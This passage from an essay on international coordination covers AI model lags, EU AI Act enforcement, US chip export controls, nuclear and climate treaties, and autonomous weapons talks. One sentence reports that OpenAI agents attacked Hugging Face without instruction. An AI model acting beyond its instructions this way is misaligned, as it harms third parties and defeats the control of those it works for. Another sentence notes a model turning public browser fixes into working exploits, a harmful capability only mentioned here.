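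It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate for cyber skills used to be six to ten months and is now lower. Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026. CAISI thinks Chinese models are falling further behind, but The Decoder notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

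The shortest estimates may also be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Raschka's estimate of three months would then be closer to six. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Even a free model can be expensive to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. Most individuals can't afford that, but a government or a large company can. But some attacks are already cheap. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

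A country that keeps a dangerous ability inside closed models gains perhaps three to eight months before the ability becomes free to download. This delay has some value, because software makers can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. But the effect of a ban on open releases depends on which country imposes it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. An American ban would not have changed the overall lag, while a Chinese ban could have raised it to as much as 177 days.

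These lags may understate what the United States could achieve by slowing its own companies. If Chinese developers have been training on the output of American models, as the White House claims, they owe part of their speed to those models and would lose that help if American companies stopped producing better ones.

### Europe's rules for foreign companies

A government can reach foreign companies by making its rules a condition of selling to its people. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies its rules for general-purpose AI models to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. All providers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss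 of control.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

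Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the EU's AI Act. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, though the Act still applies to both.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned the safety and security of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been,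 whether they had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed. In one of the incidents, in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to.

The law can also protect people outside Europe. If a company tests a model for dangerous abilities so that it can sell the model in Paris, the same tests cover the model it sells in Texas. The company could instead release a weaker version in Europe or stay out of the European market, but either choice costs it money.

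Enforcement has practical limits. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. Uuk quotes a complaint from an open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

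A more basic limit is that Europe's power over AI companies comes from the profit they would lose by leaving its market. That may be enough to secure documents and safety tests, but a company that expected superintelligence to decide the future of the world would be unlikely to drop out of the race to avoid losing 3% of its turnover. It could also build a dangerous model outside Europe and use it only internally, without putting it on the European market. The Commission seems to accept that European law is not enough, because it has renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

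### American control over chips

The United States has a different kind of power, because developers need advanced chips to train frontier models, and Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones. The foreign direct product rule lets the US government control some goods made abroad with American technology. The October 2023 limits on sales to third countries rely on this rule and also cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains.

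In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow some sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best. The conditions included a 25% tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese links, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) attributes these figures to a congressional committee.

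China then kept many of the chips out. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese processors. A government desperate to build superintelligence quickly would probably have let them in. But Beijing may also have been thinking of a longer contest, in which dependence on American chips would be a weakness.

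Access also tightened from the American side in November 2026. Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries' data centres. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that existing data centres with such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil and to the four Asian countries where much of the renting had taken place, although some American companies are exempt.

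The US government is trying to control how foreign companies use chips they already own. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips in a foreign data centre can require a new authorization if the owner starts renting them to certain customers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal power to regulate such rentals. Officials had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give them authority over it.

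Martin Lau, president of the Chinese company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His remark agrees with Remler's account of Chinese laboratories short of computing power. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, which suggests that the renting was large-scale. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects no overall loss because other customers want the chips.

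The controls also have other gaps. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes widespread reports of smuggling. It also cites a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, a newer type that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, but they would not show whether the developers smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad.

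It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of about three months shows that they have not kept Chinese developers far behind on public tests, though the lag might have been shorter with unlimited chips. Each time Washington uses its control over chips, it also gives China more reason to develop replacements. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress.

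Chip controls limit what a rival can build, but they do not make anyone more careful, and a laboratory with too few chips might skip safety work to keep up. So far, the United States has mostly used its control over chips to stay ahead. To improve safety abroad, it would have to sell chips on condition that buyers follow certain precautions, and then check that they did, perhaps with monitoring built into the chips.

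### How few countries matter

The leading models in Epoch's comparison all come from American or Chinese companies. Frontier AI therefore differs from the laboratory example, in which the regulating country had a quarter of the laboratories. If that country had 15 of the 20 and made all 15 safe, the yearly risk would fall from 18.2% to 4.9%, provided none of them left the country.

In the short run, the United States could therefore regulate frontier AI alone, because its companies have the most capable models and no foreign company could immediately offer the same abilities. If the rules slowed those companies down, how long the protection lasted would depend on how far behind their foreign competitors were. A safety test that delayed an American release by a month would leave most of a three-month lead intact. A year-long pause would probably use up the lead and put Chinese companies in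 front, unless they slowed down too or had depended on copying American models.

China could not make the world safe from frontier AI by regulating only its own companies, because American companies would go on building more capable models. Most other countries have even less influence. Britain could regulate every developer on its territory and still not do much about the danger from the leading American and Chinese models. Europe can do more because so many people there buy AI services. Countries that host large data centres also have some influence, because they can decide who uses them. In November 2026, for example, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

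## Nuclear weapons and ecological damage

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946 and over damage to the atmosphere since the 1980s. Most of Harari's argument fits the record on nuclear weapons, though perhaps his conclusion that everyone loses does not. The argument fits the record on the atmosphere much less well, because no country gains anything by polluting first.

### The Baruch Plan

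In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to stop making them and dispose of those it had, but only once a system of international control was working. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the mines, and inspect all countries. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

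Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on making or using nuclear weapons and destroy any they had within three months after the ban took effect. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the plan had broken down at that point, the Americans would have kept the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building any. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect against Soviet opposition. The Soviet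 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. If Stalin preferred having a bomb to a world in which nobody had one, the two countries were not in an assurance game, and no reassurance would have been enough. Negotiators can reduce the risk of disarming first by splitting disarmament into small steps and verifying each one before the next. That was hard in 1946 because only the United States had bombs to give up.

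### How arsenals grew and shrank

The United States had nine nuclear bombs in 1946. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and has since fallen by more than 80%. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

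The United States and the Soviet Union began to agree on limits once each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, mainly because its submarines would survive. Extra warheads then brought little advantage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they agreed to stay vulnerable by restricting missile defences to two sites each. Stronger defences might have tempted one country to strike first, if it expected to shoot down most of the missiles its weakened rival had left.

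Disputes over missile defence have complicated nuclear arms control ever since. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile-defence programme, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In May 2026, China and Russia condemned President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield as a threat to strategic stability, GDN Online reported.

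Limits also required weapons that the other side could count. Missile silos and submarine yards are large enough to photograph from space, so the early treaties limited what satellites could see, and later ones added inspections:

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments that detect explosions and fallout from a distance |
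| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites, with a promise not to interfere with them |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, and permanent monitors outside a missile factory in each country |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers per side | Satellites, missile-test data and inspections |
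| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers per side | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing for another 14 years. Reliable limits on warheads required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted only in the late 1980s. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile, have its nose cone removed, and count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design.

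Treaties explain only part of the fall in the number of nuclear weapons. The biggest cuts came as the Cold War was ending, when each side had much less reason to fear the other. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections.

### Where nuclear arms control stands in December 2026

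New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and also stopped exchanging data, though Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they were still observing the numerical limits.

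President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026), but China refused to join. The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both countries saw a need to start talks quickly. In August, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

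China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two but growing. SIPRI's estimate rose from 600 warheads to 620 in a year, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *핵전력 증강 속도 내는 북·중…군비통제 실패에 ‘경쟁’ 가속화* (2026). Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. Reaching that number would require China to add roughly 75 to 95 a year, around four times the latest increase. That is possible, since SIPRI's estimate had risen by 100 the year before, but such forecasts can be badly wrong, as the missile gap showed. France is also expanding its arsenal, and its president has said it will stop publishing the total, according to Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy* (2026). SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

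A third large arsenal makes it harder to agree on how many warheads each country may have. Suppose the United States insists on having at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on having at least as many as the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. Russia complicates matters further by saying that British and French weapons should count too.

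Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of its kind. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

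China, Russia and the United States have not agreed on who should limit their weapons first. Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. The United States has roughly 4,000, so after that cut it would still have about three times as many as China. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement at the summit did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. This could be a small concession, or he may just have left it out of a short speech.

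Chinese and American officials have also met quietly this year to discuss American accusations that China has resumed nuclear testing. Very small underground explosions are hard to detect from abroad. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests would allow on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

### Did the nuclear race leave everyone worse off?

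Many deterrence theorists think the bomb made both superpowers safer. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear-armed states have little reason to attack one another, because no conquest is worth the loss of their own cities. He also thought that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might be good for peace. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other in more than four decades of hostility, although the great powers had fought two world wars in the previous half-century. If the bomb prevented another such war, a successful Baruch Plan could have led to millions of deaths.

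Luck may also have played a part. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system warned of incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years would be 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%. At 5% a year it would be 2%. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it can't rule out a risk that would be intolerable over a few centuries.

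Waltz's argument also assumes that leaders are well informed and sensible. Matt Korda, a SIPRI researcher quoted in Kyunghyang Shinmun, says growing authoritarianism in some nuclear-armed states makes this assumption unsafe. SIPRI's director says the recent conflict between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan challenges the logic of deterrence.

Waltz defended the possession of nuclear weapons, but even if he was right, his argument does not justify an arsenal of 70,000, because he thought a small force able to survive an attack was enough. Other theorists disagree, including Matthew Kroenig, who argues that the side with more warheads tends to get its way in a crisis, though critics dispute his evidence. A Brookings Institution study put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Harari's claim that both sides lose is therefore easier to defend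 for the later build-up than for the original decision to build the bomb.

### Why climate change is different

Climate change is mainly a problem of free-riding. Suppose there are ten countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and produces benefits worth 50, which all ten share equally. Each gets 5, so a country that acts alone loses 5. If all ten act, each pays 10 and receives 50, for a gain of 40.

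| Other countries that cut emissions | Payoff to a country that cuts | Payoff to a country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 9 | 40 | 45 |

Each country does better by 5 if it doesn't cut its emissions, whatever the other nine do. This is a prisoner's dilemma but not a race, because a country gains nothing by burning coal before the others. Verification alone would not help, because even a government that was certain the other nine were cutting their emissions would still do better by not cutting its own.

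Small groups can do better. If three countries agree to act together, each pays 10 and receives 15. None has a reason to leave, because the remaining two would gain nothing by continuing and would probably stop. But a group of four is unstable. Each member gains 10, while a country that left would gain 15, because the other three would still benefit from continuing. The other seven countries benefit from the group of three without paying anything.

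Real countries don't benefit equally from cuts, which helps a little. A large country that received 30% of the benefits would get 15 from its own cuts, so it would make them even if no other country did. But competition can make the problem worse, because factories may move to countries where polluting is cheaper. The European Union therefore charges importers of some goods, such as steel and cement, for the emissions from making them.

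### The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Governments have solved one problem of this kind. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments phased out these chemicals.

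| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Agreed cuts in particular chemicals | Pledges that each country chooses for itself |
| Who has to change | A few chemical companies and their customers | Almost every industry and household |
| Penalty for staying out | Members may not trade the chemicals with outsiders | None |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund that pays the extra cost of switching | Promises of finance, with disputes over how to count it |
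| Result | Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals | Emissions are still near a record high |

The Montreal Protocol also had much better payoffs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. So the United States had reason to act alone. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, which lowered the cost for everyone. The trade ban then gave other countries a reason to join. In the ten-country example, any penalty above 5 would make cutting emissions the better choice.

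The ozone treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. A scientific panel backed by the UN concluded in 2022 that the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

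The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and ideally to 1.5°C. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and has now left again. The UN Environment Programme's latest report finds that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, at least for a time. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries fully met their pledges. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, emissions would have to fall 45% from their 2025 level by 2035, but the pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

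Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as the year before. The United States had by far the largest increase, at 133 million tonnes, while emissions fell in India, Russia and the European Union (NDTV, *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, 2026).

The latest climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed text, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU and says that many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its weakness on finance. Countries agreed on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31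 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The failure probably matters less than it sounds, because the pact was a political statement that would not have forced anyone to cut emissions.

The Paris Agreement has not necessarily failed. The outlook has improved since governments adopted it, when UN projections pointed to 3°C to 3.5°C of warming. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pledges and how much from cheaper clean energy.

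### Cheap solar power and solar geoengineering

Competition between states helped make solar power cheap. Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, partly to build its own solar industry. China then subsidized its manufacturers, who took over most of the market, and the price of solar panels fell by around 90% during the 2010s. In Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026), UN climate chief Simon Stiell says renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world, and that solar power has grown seven times faster than expected a decade ago.

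Cheap technology can remove the free-rider problem without a treaty. If the cost of cutting emissions in the example fell from 10 to 4, each country would gain 1 by acting alone, whatever the others did. Countries would still compete for factories and exports, but this kind of race benefits outsiders. Cheap solar power has not yet solved the climate problem, partly because the world's demand for energy keeps growing.

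Solar geoengineering creates the opposite danger, that a single country might do too much. The most discussed method is to spray tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost around $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which many governments could afford. The spraying could change rainfall in other countries, and if it stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

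Economists call this a "free-driver" problem. Suppose one country wants no cooling, another wants 0.3°C and a third wants 1°C. If any of them can act alone, all three get 1°C of cooling unless the others find a way to stop it. One government's decision could therefore affect everyone, but acting first brings no special advantage, so a country has little reason to hurry just because a rival might do the same.

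### What carries over to AI and bioengineering

The dispute over who goes first could easily recur with AI. The United States has the best models, so it would want inspections before it gave up its lead, while China would want the United States to slow down before it opened its laboratories to inspectors. The position is better than in 1946 in one respect, because both countries now have frontier developers. Each therefore has something to give up, and they could give it up in stages.

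Mutual vulnerability is harder to reproduce with AI. The superpowers accepted limits on nuclear weapons after they had reached a stalemate that neither could expect to break. A government that thinks superintelligence would give it a decisive victory has no such reason to stop. Losing control of AI would threaten both sides, but no one has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas the world had seen Hiroshima before Baruch made his offer.

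AI models and dangerous biology laboratories are also harder to count than warheads. A developer can easily copy model weights, and a dangerous laboratory may look like any other from the air. Data centres are easier to find, but a treaty that limited only computing power could repeat the mistake of SALT I by giving developers more reason to look for algorithms that get more from each chip.

Some uses of bioengineering have substitutes, as CFCs did. Couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can often have their embryos tested instead of edited, so most of them would lose little from a ban on editing. Harari suggests a similar substitute for AI when he asks people to use existing systems for medicine and transport, but these would not satisfy a company or government that wants superintelligence for the power it might bring. Outsiders are also less likely to catch cheats. Scientists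 caught the makers of CFC-11 by detecting the gas in the air, but a secret AI model leaves no such trace, and a secretly engineered germ may leave none until it escapes.

The example of solar power applies best to safety research. A government that develops a cheaper way to make AI safe pays the whole cost while other countries share the benefit, so governments will probably spend too little on it. But if careful development became nearly as fast and cheap as careless development, companies would give up little by being careful, even without a treaty. Governments could compete to supply such methods, as they competed to supply solar panels, if they were willing to let their rivals use them.

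## AI: autonomous weapons and frontier models

The phrase "AI arms race" covers two contests. Armies are developing weapons that can find and attack targets without a human operator, which Harari called killer robots in his speech. A few companies, most of them American, are competing to build the most capable general-purpose models. Different people would have to hold back in each contest, and they give different reasons for not doing so.

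### Why weapons become autonomous

A UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years trying to agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), defines one as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The experts settled on a text in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), this text excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. A drone that steers itself into a tank its pilot has picked would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

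Jamming is a major reason armies want more autonomy in drones. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its camera over a radio link, which the enemy can drown out with a stronger signal. Some Russian and Ukrainian drones avoid jamming by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and can snag. Others carry software that keeps following a target after the pilot has selected it, so the drone can finish its attack even if the link is cut. Once a drone can recognize a tank well enough to follow it, letting it search for tanks by itself mostly requires better software.

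Speed matters most in defence. If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, the crew has 67 seconds to respond if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and 22 seconds if it flies at 900. Navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically since about 1980, and few people object to them, because they shoot at objects over open water.

Only some of this pressure works the way Harari describes. If one side's weapons react within a second, a side that waits for a human to approve every shot will probably lose the exchange, so each has reason to match the other. But an army whose drones keep losing their signal would want autonomous ones even if it were certain the enemy would never build any. In the payoff table's terms, T is greater than R for that army, so trust alone would not persuade it to hold back.

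### What armies have used so far

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that a race towards greater autonomy was well under way (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said armies were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Al-Monitor (2026), covering the same appeal, reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans. Both statements can be true because many autonomous weapons attack objects rather than people. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

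The best-known disputed case of autonomous weapons use is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters and could strike without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets without an operator.

Ground robots in Ukraine have mostly carried supplies to infantry and evacuated people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widely used. Outsiders struggle to establish much more, because the same drone can attack with or without a pilot's approval, depending on its software, and the wreckage may not show whether a pilot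 approved the attack.

### Who wants a treaty

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The number of states in favour rose from 152 to 166 in the second year, as the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes, and has since stayed close to that level while the requests became stronger:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
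|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report from the Secretary-General |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finish the experts' draft, with a view to negotiating later |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move on to negotiations |

The First Committee handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does. The five states that voted against in October were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. The United States had voted for the much milder 2023 resolution.

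American officials have given fairly consistent reasons for opposing a treaty. In 2023, they feared that it would stop law-abiding countries from using a technology that could save lives (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to 日本時事新聞, the United States said in a November 2026 working paper that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because governments could update it quickly and apply it without waiting for ratification. A government that sincerely believes autonomous weapons make war less harmful would rather both sides have them than neither, a situation game theorists call a deadlock.

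Some governments seem to object even to non-binding measures. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles, Reuters reported. The United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved fast. The United States also voted against a 2025 resolution whose main practical step was to arrange informal discussions of military AI. The resolution passed by 167 to 5, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

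China abstained in October. It says it favours a binding agreement "when the conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations regards this as calculated ambiguity, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The phrase would equally suit a government that is waiting for its rivals to commit themselves and one that wants to finish its own weapons first.

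Supporters of a binding protocol include most African and Latin American states, and some countries that it could restrict more. Ukraine was among those that backed or could accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, even though it depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia. A protocol would probably restrict Ukraine little for now, because it could wait until after the war to join.

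### What the Geneva conference decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A state is bound only by the protocols it joins. The members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, and finished early on 21 November. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the result:

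| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Decision | A document whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that members agreed to "develop" a document because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will also recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol. This is some progress, since their previous task was only to list elements that such a document might contain.

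Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the members had not agreed to start negotiations. Campaigners blamed Russia in particular for obstructing the talks (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). The members could not adopt an agenda.

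The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision that the other 127 support. The experts' 2028 report also needs consensus. The experts have agreed on fairly general elements: humans must remain in command, armies should limit where and for how long a weapon operates, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC also wants bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict, but the experts did not agree on either.

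The states that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty now has well over 150 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew because they wanted mines to defend their borders. This is a very clear case of states giving up restraint because a rival had not accepted it, but it came more than two decades after the treaty took effect, and most members have stayed.

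The CCW did succeed in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. 111 states have joined that protocol. Armies gave up little, because they could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and had other ways to disable soldiers. Autonomy is much more useful to them than blinding, so a ban on all autonomous weapons would be far harder to obtain. A ban on only the unpredictable ones might be more like the laser ban, since commanders already have reason to avoid a weapon that could hit their own troops.

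### A supplier that refused

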